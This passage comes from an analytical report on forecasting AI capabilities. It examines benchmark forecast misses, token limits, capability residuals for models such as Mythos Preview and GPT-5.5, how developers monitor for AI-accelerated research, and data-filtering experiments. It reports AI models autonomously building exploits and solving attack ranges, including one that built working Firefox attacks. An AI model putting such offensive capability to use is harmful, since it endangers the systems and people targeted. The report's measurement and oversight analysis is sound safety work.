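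In principle, an analyst could separate these errors. Putting the new models' actual capability into the old S-curve would remove the error in forecasting capability, and running the new models in the original simple set-up would remove the effect of elicitation. Any remaining error would come from a change in the link between capability and score. This is difficult with Elo because a rating is meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool, and the pool changes. Published scores also come from many set-ups, so only a partial diagnosis is possible.

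Better elicitation by testers is unlikely to explain the miss on the simple SWE-bench forecast, since Anthropic's tools were about as basic as those in the forecast. A faster rise in general capability would explain it, as would a change in the link between general capability and SWE-bench scores. There were early signs that Elo was an unreliable guide to autonomous work. GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had Elo ratings of 1285 and 1284, but in the same simple set-up GPT-4o scored 21% on SWE-bench to Claude's 33%, and 12.5% on Cybench to Claude's 20%.

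Developers then began to train models specifically for long tasks. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% a few months later. Codex-Max is specialised for programming, so specialised training probably explains some of the increase. Pimpale and colleagues had limited their simple forecasts to non-specialised models and warned that reasoning models might improve faster than their curves implied.

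Elicitation could account for much of the error on Cybench. The strong-elicitation forecast was only 11 points above the simple one, compared with 33 points on SWE-bench, and Pimpale and colleagues suspected that few people had yet tried hard to raise Cybench scores. The best public set-up raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's SWE-bench score by 1.2 on the logit scale. Adding the same amount to the simple Cybench forecast gives a strong-elicitation forecast of 80% for January 2026, instead of 66%.

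A faster rise in general capability can't be the only cause, because it would have pushed scores on both benchmarks above their strong-elicitation forecasts, and SWE-bench came in slightly below. Errors in the SWE-bench tasks may have lowered its scores, though, so general capability could still have risen faster than expected. The most likely explanation is a mixture of causes, in which a changed link between general capability and benchmark scores accounts for much of the miss on SWE-bench, and elicitation adds to the miss on Cybench.

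### From general capability to time horizons

The scale behind the ECI is a broader measure of general capability than Elo. As described earlier, it predicted METR's time horizons with an R² of 0.85, where R² is the share of variation that a prediction accounts for. The median for single benchmarks was 0.62. The equation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is

```
time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)
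```

where C is the model's capability. GPT-5's value of 2.65 gives about 3 hours. The best models were gaining 0.55 units a year, which multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 and is equivalent to a doubling about every 4 months.

The R² of 0.85 shows that the equation works for models from the same period, but not that it can predict later ones, because the models used to check it were a random 40% of the sample rather than the newest. The figure is probably also imprecise, because the full sample appears to have had about 26 models, which would leave about ten for checking. With ten models, the 95% confidence interval around an R² of 0.85 runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.96, which includes the 0.62 for single benchmarks.

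The results for single benchmarks are even less certain. Twenty of the 38 benchmarks shared fewer than five models with METR's data, so they were left out of the comparison. The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath had an R² of 0.97, but with only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than guessing the average time horizon for every model. That is odd, because SWE-bench Verified is a programming benchmark and METR's tasks are mostly software tasks. The probable explanation is that results from such small samples are erratic.

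Later models provide a better test. If capability rose by 0.55 units a year from GPT-5's release in August 2025, the equation gives a time horizon of about 8 hours for February 2026 and about 12 hours for April. METR's estimates were about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in April. The equation therefore predicted both time horizons about two months too late. This is good for an equation fitted in 2025, although METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide that a much worse forecast would also have fallen inside it.

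Forecasters still have to convert an accurate time horizon into a date for a particular capability. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's time horizons to predict when AI would replace human programmers at a leading AI company. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe "huge weaknesses" in this approach. Nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace these programmers, and forecasters disagree about how sharply the trend should bend upwards. Lifland et al. now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at leading AI companies, which is closer to the outcome they want to predict.

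### Extrapolating cyber time horizons directly

AISI extrapolates its cyber time horizons without using a measure of general capability. Two models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both of its trends, which had doubling times of 8 and 4.7 months.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes when Anthropic released it at the end of September 2025. By a rough calculation, the 8-month doubling trend would give about 28 minutes just over six months later, and the 4.7-month trend about 40. A later AISI analysis of models released up to April 2026 put the best models at roughly 2 hours, under the same limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The two analyses may have fitted the data differently, but only a very large difference in method could explain a gap of that size.

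The 4.7-month doubling time did not depend on any one model. It stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out each of the earlier models in turn. The past trend was therefore fairly well measured, but the forecast based on it still failed.

For comparison, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks since late 2024. Software engineering is a broader skill than hacking, so the similar rates suggest that hacking ability had mostly been rising along with programming ability. Adding Mythos Preview shortened the software doubling time only to 4 months, although the model was well ahead of the cyber trend. It was also ahead of trend on Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, so it may have improved more in hacking than in programming generally. But the cyber and software tasks were both close to saturation by then, so neither set could measure the size of the jump well.

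### How token limits change the trend

The limit of 2.5 million tokens keeps results comparable across models, but it also affects the growth rate. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these determine a high time horizon.

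Newer models also make better use of extra tokens than older ones, so a low token limit hides more of their ability. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the time horizon of one recent model rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the best models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. If the same correction applied to the whole period since late 2024, a doubling time of 4.7 months would become about 2.9 months.

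The choice of token limit can move a forecast date by more than a year. If experts set the danger threshold at a time horizon of 14 hours, the best models have already reached it with a limit of 50 million tokens. With a limit of 2.5 million, their time horizon is 2 hours, and the remaining 2.8 doublings would take another 13 months at a rate of one doubling every 4.7 months.

The right token limit depends on how much an attacker is willing to spend. In AISI's Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security. At that price, a run that reaches a limit of 2.5 million tokens costs about $6. An attacker with a serious target would surely spend more, so forecasts based on trends measured at that limit are likely to give dates that are too late.

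METR (2026) recommends reporting a raw score only when extra spending hardly changes it. AISI found one such case in HealthBench, a medical benchmark on which every model levelled off within its usual token limit. Extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an attack and seeing whether it succeeds. This could distort a forecast based on general capability. If the general score comes mostly from tests that level off early, while hacking scores keep rising with the token budget, the relationship between the two will change with the token limit.

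Testing at high token limits takes a lot of compute, so it would help to predict the results from shorter runs. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* reports that 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. The full evaluation takes five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. The paper also reports that new models solve tasks older models couldn't, and that these tasks are hard to predict from the older models' results. Shorter runs may therefore show that a model is better than the last one without showing which attacks it can now carry out.

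### Running out of hard tasks

AISI can't precisely estimate an 80% time horizon for a model that never fails. The longest task in its suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved those six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and also the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

Six tasks are too few to establish even that a model is 80% reliable at that length. A model that can solve 80% of day-long hacking tasks has a 26% chance of solving all six in a random sample. The data are also consistent with a model that would solve nearly all tasks ten times as long. AISI can say these models are ahead of the old trend, but it can't measure a new trend with these tasks.

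AISI's cyber ranges are longer and harder. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that on "The Last Ones", a 32-step AISI range, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22. Counting steps showed progress before any model had finished the range. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester using the 2.5 million token limit would have seen every attempt fail.

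Results also changed between versions of the same model. The version of Mythos Preview that finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts never finished a second range, "Cooling Tower". A later version finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. A forecast that assigns each model a single release date and score misses improvements like this.

AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve its later range, Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, and an infrastructure problem ended the twelfth. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The test was scored only as solved or unsolved, and the success rate rose from zero to 100% between one model and the next, so forecasters had no trend in earlier results to extrapolate.

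The router error also made the range easier than the one AISI's forecast covered, because the models could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation. Without these differences, the models might have needed longer or failed more often, and nobody knows whether the forecast would still have been correct.

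Still, the miss fits a pattern of forecasts that were too low. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI raised its forecasts throughout 2026 and that progress still exceeded them. Forecasters who use their evidence well should revise down about as often as up, so a run of upward revisions suggests that AISI kept giving too much weight to the older, slower trend.

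AISI now sees no evidence that the acceleration will slow, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. The Cybench, time-horizon and Zero Energy forecasts all predicted slower progress than occurred, but these three misses are no more independent than correlated benchmarks. They involve a small number of models from the same few companies, and a single unexpected acceleration in general capability could have caused all of them.

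### A survey of expert forecasts in biology

Experts have also predicted dates that were too late. Those surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute typically expected AI to reach several key thresholds in biology around 2030. Soon after the survey, testers found that an existing model had already reached one of them by matching top virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work.

This mistake was different from AISI's. The experts' forecasts were off by years for a capability that existed at about the time they answered, so they needed a current measurement rather than a better growth curve. A forecaster can avoid this error by testing the best available models and showing respondents the results before asking them for a date.

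The choice of threshold may have mattered too. It is much easier to tell when a model matches virologists on a written test than when it can give a novice real help in a laboratory, which takes an uplift trial to measure. The experts may have put the date around 2030 partly because they assumed that a model that could pass the test could also give that kind of help.

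## Measured residuals: models that depart from their general level

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded AISI's forecasts of hacking ability. A trend over time can't show whether they were unusually good at hacking or just stronger overall, so an analyst needs their residuals, meaning how far their hacking scores depart from what their general capability predicts. Residuals are easier to study in ordinary skills such as coding, because far more models have scores.

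### Residuals by developer

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, compares models' benchmark scores with those predicted from a single capability number for each model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, a geography test that uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. The paper presents these results as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code than for images, and that Google DeepMind does the reverse.

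Part of the weakness comes from the data. Many scores came from outside sources that ran different models with different software, so a company with a well-tuned coding set-up could appear to have a better coding model. Each benchmark also counted towards the capability number used to predict it, which makes the residuals look smaller than they are.

According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude have done better on software engineering than their general level predicts. Their shortfall in mathematics may be shrinking, and was under 1 ECI point for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Random noise would change sign between releases, so the steady lead in software engineering probably reflects how Anthropic trains its models or how testers run them.

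OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the opposite profile. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it had a general ECI of 166, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 was 2 points behind it overall but 3 points ahead in software engineering. The gaps between a model's general and domain scores understate how far it departs from its general level, because the general index includes the mathematics and software benchmarks.

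Developers can distort a model's residual in a field without changing its ability in that field. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that makers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for well-known benchmarks. That would inflate their models' general scores and make them look weaker than expected at anything the benchmarks leave out, including hacking.

### How to build a domain-specific ECI

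The software and mathematics figures are domain-specific ECIs, which estimate a model's capability from one field's benchmarks. Epoch AI calculates them in four steps:

1. Fit the ECI equation to all the benchmarks together, which gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope.
2. Freeze the difficulties and slopes, and set aside every score from outside the field.
3. For each model, find the capability that comes closest to reproducing its remaining scores.
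4. Rescale the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as on the general index.

With a single benchmark, the third step only requires solving the ECI equation for C:

```
C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α
```

If two coding benchmarks have difficulties of 145 and 155 and slopes of 0.1, a model with a general ECI of 155 should score 73% on the first and 50% on the second. If it scores 82% and 62% instead, both results imply a coding capability of 160. The model codes as well as a typical model with a general ECI of 160, so its residual is +5 ECI points. Real benchmarks rarely agree this closely, so the estimate is the capability that minimises the squared errors across them.

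To get a 90% interval, Epoch AI repeats the third step about 10,000 times, varying the frozen values and resampling each model's benchmark results. Epoch AI requires only two benchmarks per field. With two, half of the resamples contain the same benchmark twice, so the interval mostly reflects the gap between the two results.

A domain-specific ECI can't show that one field is advancing faster than another. Suppose general capability G rises by 12 points a year while hacking ability H rises by 18, and that both started at 150. A hacking benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a true slope of 0.10 then gives

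```
score = σ(0.10 × (H − 150))
      = σ(0.10 × 1.5 × (G − 150))
      = σ(0.15 × (G − 150))
```

The joint fit has only one capability number per model, so it can't represent faster growth in hacking. Instead, it gives the benchmark a steeper slope of 0.15. When the analyst fixes that slope and refits the models on hacking scores alone, estimated progress is 12 points a year, the same as for G. The final rescaling has a similar effect because it makes every field gain exactly 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Epoch AI therefore warns against using these indices to compare long-run trends between fields.

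A sudden jump by one model does show up in its residual. If the next model has a G of 160, its expected H is 165. If its actual H is 171, it scores 89%, and the refit gives it a hacking ECI of 164. The extra 6 points of hacking ability appear as a residual of only 4, because each point of G had corresponded to 1.5 points of H.

If every later model makes the same jump, the residuals shrink as new fits absorb the jump into the benchmarks' slopes and difficulties. A benchmark run only on recent models can't reveal a jump they all share, because the fit sets the benchmark's difficulty from those models' scores.

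### What the Cyber ECI measures

The general index contains almost no hacking benchmarks, so it has no suitable difficulties and slopes to freeze. Epoch AI therefore refits the index with 34 cybersecurity benchmarks added, using its older, non-Bayesian method, and takes the frozen values from that fit. The general scores Epoch AI publishes next to the Cyber ECI still come from the ordinary index.

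This keeps hacking results out of the general score, but the residual then depends on numbers from two separate fits, and Epoch AI may update one before the other.

The benchmarks count successes differently. Some count only a model's first attempt, while Anthropic's SCONE-Bench, in which models try to exploit 405 Ethereum contracts, counts a success in any of eight attempts. A model with a 20% chance of success per attempt would score 83% under that rule. The fit treats such a benchmark as easier, so the difference causes no problem as long as every model gets the same number of attempts.

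Errors at the top of the scale matter more. ExploitGym tests models on 898 real software flaws, and a model succeeds if it can use a flaw to run its own code on the target. Its designers estimated that only 60–70% of the flaws allow this. Epoch AI therefore treats 65% as a perfect score, so a raw score of 52% counts as 80%. It found that setting the perfect score at any level of 50% or more gave similar results.

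Most of the benchmarks test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, and only one focuses on defence. None of the benchmarks that still distinguish the best models from each other tests how well they find flaws in source code. The Cyber ECI therefore mainly measures exploit development. Evidence on finding flaws comes from other sources. For example, the security firm XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

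### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Mythos Preview is about 7 months ahead of the Cyber ECI trend. Because the trend is based on release dates, that lead includes any lead in general capability. GPT-5.5 came out 16 days later, and Epoch AI put it about 3 months ahead, with a 90% interval of 1 to 5 months. Subtracting each model's general lead gives an estimate of its lead specific to hacking. Epoch AI does not do this, but its published figures allow a rough calculation.

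Since September 2024, the general ECI of record-setting reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 when the trend was at 160.1, so it was about a month behind in general capability. Its hacking ability was therefore about 4 months ahead of what its general capability predicts, slightly more than its lead over the trend in hacking ability over time.

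Epoch AI's trend data have no general capability score for Mythos Preview, so the nearest substitute is the score of 162.5 for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes Mythos 5, the Mythos model then available, as Fable 5 without safeguards. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. The trend was at 159.5 when Mythos Preview came out in April. If Mythos Preview was as capable as Fable 5, it was 3 points, or 2.5 months, ahead of the trend in general capability.

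| Model | Lead on the cyber trend | Lead on the general trend | Left for cyber alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3 months (1 to 5) | −1 month (−3 to 1) | 4 months (1 to 7) |
| Mythos Preview, using Fable 5's general score | 7 months (3 to 13) | 2.5 months (0 to 5) | 4.5 months (0 to 11) |

The intervals in the last column assume that the errors in the two leads are independent. On these figures, Mythos Preview was better at hacking than GPT-5.5 but hardly more specialised in it. Most of the difference between their cyber leads comes from general capability.

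Fable 5 is an imperfect substitute for Mythos Preview. It came out two months later and may be somewhat stronger, which would make the general lead in the table too large. Its safeguards have the opposite effect because they send some tasks to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of tasks in one index of ten tests. This probably lowers the score only slightly, because even if Opus 4.8 did 10 percentage points worse on those tasks, the overall score would fall by less than 1 point.

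The measured specialisation also depends on the choice of trend line. Several of the record-setters on the general trend are "Pro" versions, which use more computing power per answer. GPT-5.5 Pro was just over a month ahead of the general trend line, while GPT-5.5 was behind it. If the cyber trend is based mostly on standard versions, the table overstates both models' specialisation by a month or two, but this has little effect on the comparison between them.

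Anthropic's own figures suggest that Mythos Preview had a larger general lead. The model's *System Card* (2026) uses a modified version of the ECI to compare the company's progress before and after a break in the trend. Progress was 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast after the break, depending on which of three earlier models marks it. The highest ratio probably comes from the latest break, at Claude Opus 4.6, two months before Mythos Preview.

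Two months at 4.3 times the old pace equals 8.6 months of progress, which would put Mythos Preview 6.6 months ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend. Opus 4.6 was nearly 2 months behind the industry trend on Epoch AI's index, so Mythos Preview would be just under 5 months ahead of the industry trend, leaving about 2 months for hacking alone. This estimate is very rough, because the model's error bars are large and Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

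The hacking-specific part of the 7-month lead was therefore probably somewhere between 2 and 4.5 months, and it could have been zero.

### Why early comparisons missed the gap

At first, some observers argued that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5. They were partly right. Some published results came from an early checkpoint (a copy saved partway through development), and Epoch AI found its hacking ability very close to GPT-5.5's. Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April.

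Results on AISI's 32-step attack range show how the confusion arose. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), GPT-5.5 and the early version of Mythos Preview each finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. The later version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6. Even that difference is weak evidence on its own, since two equally good models would differ by at least 3 successes about a quarter of the time.

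Saturated benchmarks also hid the gap. The two leads imply a difference of about 4 points in Cyber ECI. Two models at 164 and 168, for example, would score 97% and 98% on an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.1. On a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 165, they would score 48% and 57%. The first comparisons relied heavily on easy benchmarks, and on a 40-task test like Cybench, a 1-percentage-point difference is less than one task.

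ExploitBench and ExploitGym, both released later, were hard enough to separate the models. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from these two benchmarks, along with AISI's cyber ranges and SCONE-Bench. Mythos Preview exploited every SCONE-Bench contract that Anthropic tested, so that result is only a lower bound on its ability.

The lead depends so much on a few benchmarks that a different selection might have given a noticeably different figure. The lower end of Epoch AI's interval, 3 months, equals its central estimate for GPT-5.5.

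### Specialised training or a by-product

If Mythos Preview was better at hacking than its general capability predicts, Anthropic may have trained it on hacking exercises, or the skill may have come from gains in coding and autonomous work. DeepLearning.AI reports that Anthropic did no specific security training, which supports the second explanation.

Strong programming ability probably explains some of the residual. Fable 5.1's software engineering score was 3 points above its general score, equivalent to 2.6 months of progress. If Mythos Preview had a similar lead in coding and all of it carried over to hacking, its hacking-specific lead would shrink from 4.5 months to about 2. A published software engineering score for Mythos Preview would make this estimate much firmer.

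GPT-5.5's residual gives some further support. Two companies released models in the same month whose hacking ability exceeded their general level by similar amounts, while both companies were putting a lot of effort into coding and long autonomous tasks. But both companies could also have begun training on hacking exercises, and an error in the estimated difficulty of a few new benchmarks would have raised both residuals.

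Modest general improvements may also produce large gains in building attacks, because an exploit can depend on many steps succeeding in a row. If it takes ten steps, raising the success rate per step from 80% to 93% raises the chance of completing it from 11% to 48%. This effect could account for a jump that Anthropic found, without any new hacking technique. Earlier models could rarely build exploits that let an attacker run any code they liked, whereas Mythos Preview often could.

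Scores on CyScenarioBench, the security company Irregular's test of complete attacks, closely follow general capability. Epoch AI lists scores of 0% for Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark, which both have a general ECI of about 153, and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, which has an ECI of 158. Mythos Preview scored 29.2% and Mythos 5 scored 36.7%. The by-product reading predicts this order, but the order is not strong evidence against specialised training because the three models that scored above zero all come from Anthropic.

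On this evidence, the skill looks more likely to be a by-product than a result of training on hacking exercises, but none of the evidence comes from a comparison in which only the training changed. The difference matters because developers could delay the skill by leaving out those exercises only if the exercises were its source.

### Using general capability to detect faster AI research

One dangerous capability that developers watch for is the ability to speed up AI research. If AI did this, models would improve faster in every field, so the effect would show up in general capability. Subtracting general capability would remove the effect the analyst is looking for.

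Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. The company now looks for such an acceleration in the slope of its capability index, which it says covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It keeps only its own record-setting models, fits one straight line before the break and another after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. It also repeated the fit for each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break at the time.

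In this calculation, a model's strength in one field becomes the confound. Suppose half of the benchmarks test coding and a new model is 6 points better at coding than at everything else. The index rises by an extra 3 points, which looks like 2.6 months of general progress at a rate of 14 points a year. Anthropic says the choice of benchmarks is its greatest uncertainty. Few of its benchmarks are hard enough for a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which adds to the error.

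Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview's progress did not reflect a doubling caused by AI. The researchers behind the main advances told the company that AI models had not helped them much with that work. Anthropic considers this its most direct evidence, but kept the details private.

It also argued that when individuals work faster, overall progress speeds up by less, because testing ideas takes computing power. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about 4 times as productive, and Anthropic calculated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that gain. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, those figures imply that a fourfold gain makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

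The index's history is a reason for some caution about the slope. The general ECI rose by 6 points a year among record-setting models that did not reason at length before answering, and by 14 points a year among those that did. The slope more than doubled around the end of 2024 because of a new way of training models, and there was no sign that AI was doing the research. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in three of the four measures of progress it examined.

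In its later review of Anthropic, METR gave AI much more of the credit. According to Zvi, the doubling METR found since October 2025 was probably due mostly to AI doing AI research. That period includes Mythos Preview, whose advances Anthropic had attributed to people. Both accounts can be right if AI contributed much more to later models. Zvi also reports that adding unreleased models raised the estimated slope ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9, so the result depends on the choice of models as well as benchmarks.

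### Results to December 2026

In May, AISI could not tell whether the jump in hacking ability was a one-off or the start of a faster trend. Judged by the general index, the answer seemed to change over the following six months. The table compares four scores with the trend Epoch AI fitted to record-setting models released up to June.

| Model | Release in 2026 | General ECI | Trend on that date | Lead |
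|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 158.7 | 160.1 | −1 month |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 162.0 | 0.5 months |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 163.7 | −2 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 174 | 167.9 | 5 months |

By mid-August, no model had beaten Fable 5 and the trend was 2 points above its score, so an analyst might have reported a slowdown. GPT-6 Astra later reached 169, and Fable 5.2 reached 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that Fable 5.2's score is above the earlier trend but call it "just one data point". The score is at the top of the 90% prediction interval for that week, about 164 to 174.

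Comparisons this fine depend on when Epoch AI calculated the scores. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 in its first analysis to 169 in November, a change equal to 2.5 months of progress. A switch to Bayesian scoring explains at most part of such changes, since it moved recent models' scores by only about 1 point on average.

The new method can also estimate how likely one model is to be more capable than another, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. For example, Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. A similar probability that a model's hacking ability exceeds its general level would be more informative than a single residual, but the Cyber ECI still uses the older method.

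Epoch AI's Cyber ECI analysis dates from June, before GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2. Based on its general score alone, Fable 5.2 should be about 5 months ahead of the old cyber trend. If it is 7 months ahead, as Mythos Preview was, only about 2 of those months would reflect ability specific to hacking.

Measuring such a residual would now require harder tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, one of the benchmarks that had separated Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5. Success rates on AISI's Zero Energy range don't distinguish GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra either. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that the only remaining difference was cost, with a median of $429 per successful run for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

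Less capable models can also carry out serious attacks. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 studied published security fixes and built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each and without human help. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had a general ECI of 152 in June, which the trend for the best models had passed the previous October.

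## Training experiments: changing one capability and holding the rest fixed

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell for certain what made Mythos Preview good at hacking, because each new model differs from the last in size, data and training methods at once. A training experiment changes only one of these. Researchers might train two models that differ only in whether their data included virology papers, then give both the same danger and general benchmarks. If the model trained without the papers scores lower on all of them, the papers mattered for general capability. If it scores lower only on the danger benchmarks, those benchmarks measure something that general capability doesn't provide.

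This design also avoids several problems with capability-adjusted residuals. If a model's level in a field is its general capability plus a part specific to the field (L = G + S), the gap between two models is the difference in G plus the difference in S. When G hardly differs, nearly all of the gap comes from S, so the analyst doesn't need to fit a line that predicts danger scores from general ones. Noise is still a problem because the measured gap includes the noise in both scores.

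### Removing hazardous text from the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and scientific papers, and others on the same material after filtering out documents related to biological weapons. The strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, removing about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version used a second program in the final stage to keep flagged documents that only looked hazardous. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models did not get less training.

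The danger benchmark was the biology part of WMDP, in two modified forms. Three other models could answer 405 of its 1,273 questions from the answer options alone, so the multiple-choice form kept only the other 868. The second form hid the options and checked which answer the model rated as the most likely continuation of the question. Guessing would score about 25% on either form.

| Training data | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, options hidden | MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | Average of four general benchmarks |
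|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

When the answer options were hidden, the strong filter reduced the model's accuracy to chance. On multiple choice, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance, and the filter removed about 8 of those points. The average general-capability score fell by only half a point.

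The rise in the general average under the weaker filter comes almost entirely from one reading test, where the model gained 7 points. Removing virology papers is unlikely to improve a model's reading, so other changes in the data or chance differences between training runs can evidently move a single benchmark by several points. The fall in danger scores is harder to attribute to chance, because it appeared with all four combinations of filters that O'Brien and colleagues tried. The average of the two WMDP scores was between 29.9% and 31.0% with these filters, compared with 39.7% without filtering.

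The filtering experiment shows that WMDP measures knowledge a model can lack while its general scores stay the same, even though WMDP looked almost interchangeable with a general benchmark in the correlation studies. The two findings are compatible. If developers trained nearly all public models on similar scientific text, WMDP scores and general scores would rise together across those models, but would diverge once someone removed part of that text. A high correlation across models is therefore poor evidence that a danger benchmark measures nothing beyond general capability.

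It is less clear how much of the missing knowledge is specific to weapons. Only four of the 57 MMLU subjects are biological or medical enough to overlap with the filter, so a loss of harmless biology would barely lower the general average. O'Brien and colleagues limit their finding of no net loss to abilities outside biology.

The filtered models also did well on an open-book test, in which each question came with a passage containing the answer. They lacked the facts themselves but could still read and reason well enough to use them when given. A low score on a knowledge test therefore does not show how large the danger from general capability could be.

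Unlearning is an alternative to filtering in which developers train a finished model to suppress a subject. O'Brien and colleagues tested a method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. It lowered danger scores about as much as filtering did, with similarly small effects on general scores. However, the suppression was much less durable under further training. The knowledge probably remained in some form, so a low danger score after unlearning is weaker evidence of a low S than the same score after filtering.

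### Whether the gap grows with model size

A forecaster needs to know whether filtering training data lowers a danger score once or keeps slowing its growth. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of many sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small are too weak for tests of real dangerous capabilities, so they tried to remove medicine as a stand-in while keeping biology. They filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents, since a harmless article can contain a few hazardous sentences.

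The largest models with token filtering scored around chance on two medical exams but were not noticeably worse at biology, other sciences or the humanities. Rathi and Radford also calculated that an unfiltered model would need about 30 times less compute to predict medical text as badly as a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with document filtering, and more than 7,000 times less to match one trained with token filtering. Both ratios grew with model size.

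If the computing used to train the best models grows fivefold a year, a 30-fold handicap would take about 2 years to make up and a 7,000-fold handicap about 5.5 years. These are not forecasts, because the handicaps were measured in small models by how well they predict medical articles, which is far from practical skill. The handicap's growth with scale matters more than these figures. A growing handicap acts less like the one-time cut in S from the earlier example and more like a lower growth rate, so it would delay distant thresholds most.

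*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went beyond filtering and actively suppressed medical knowledge throughout the main stage of training. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model at predicting medical articles. Stronger suppression also made models somewhat worse at predicting the text they were supposed to learn, but this trade-off improved with model size.

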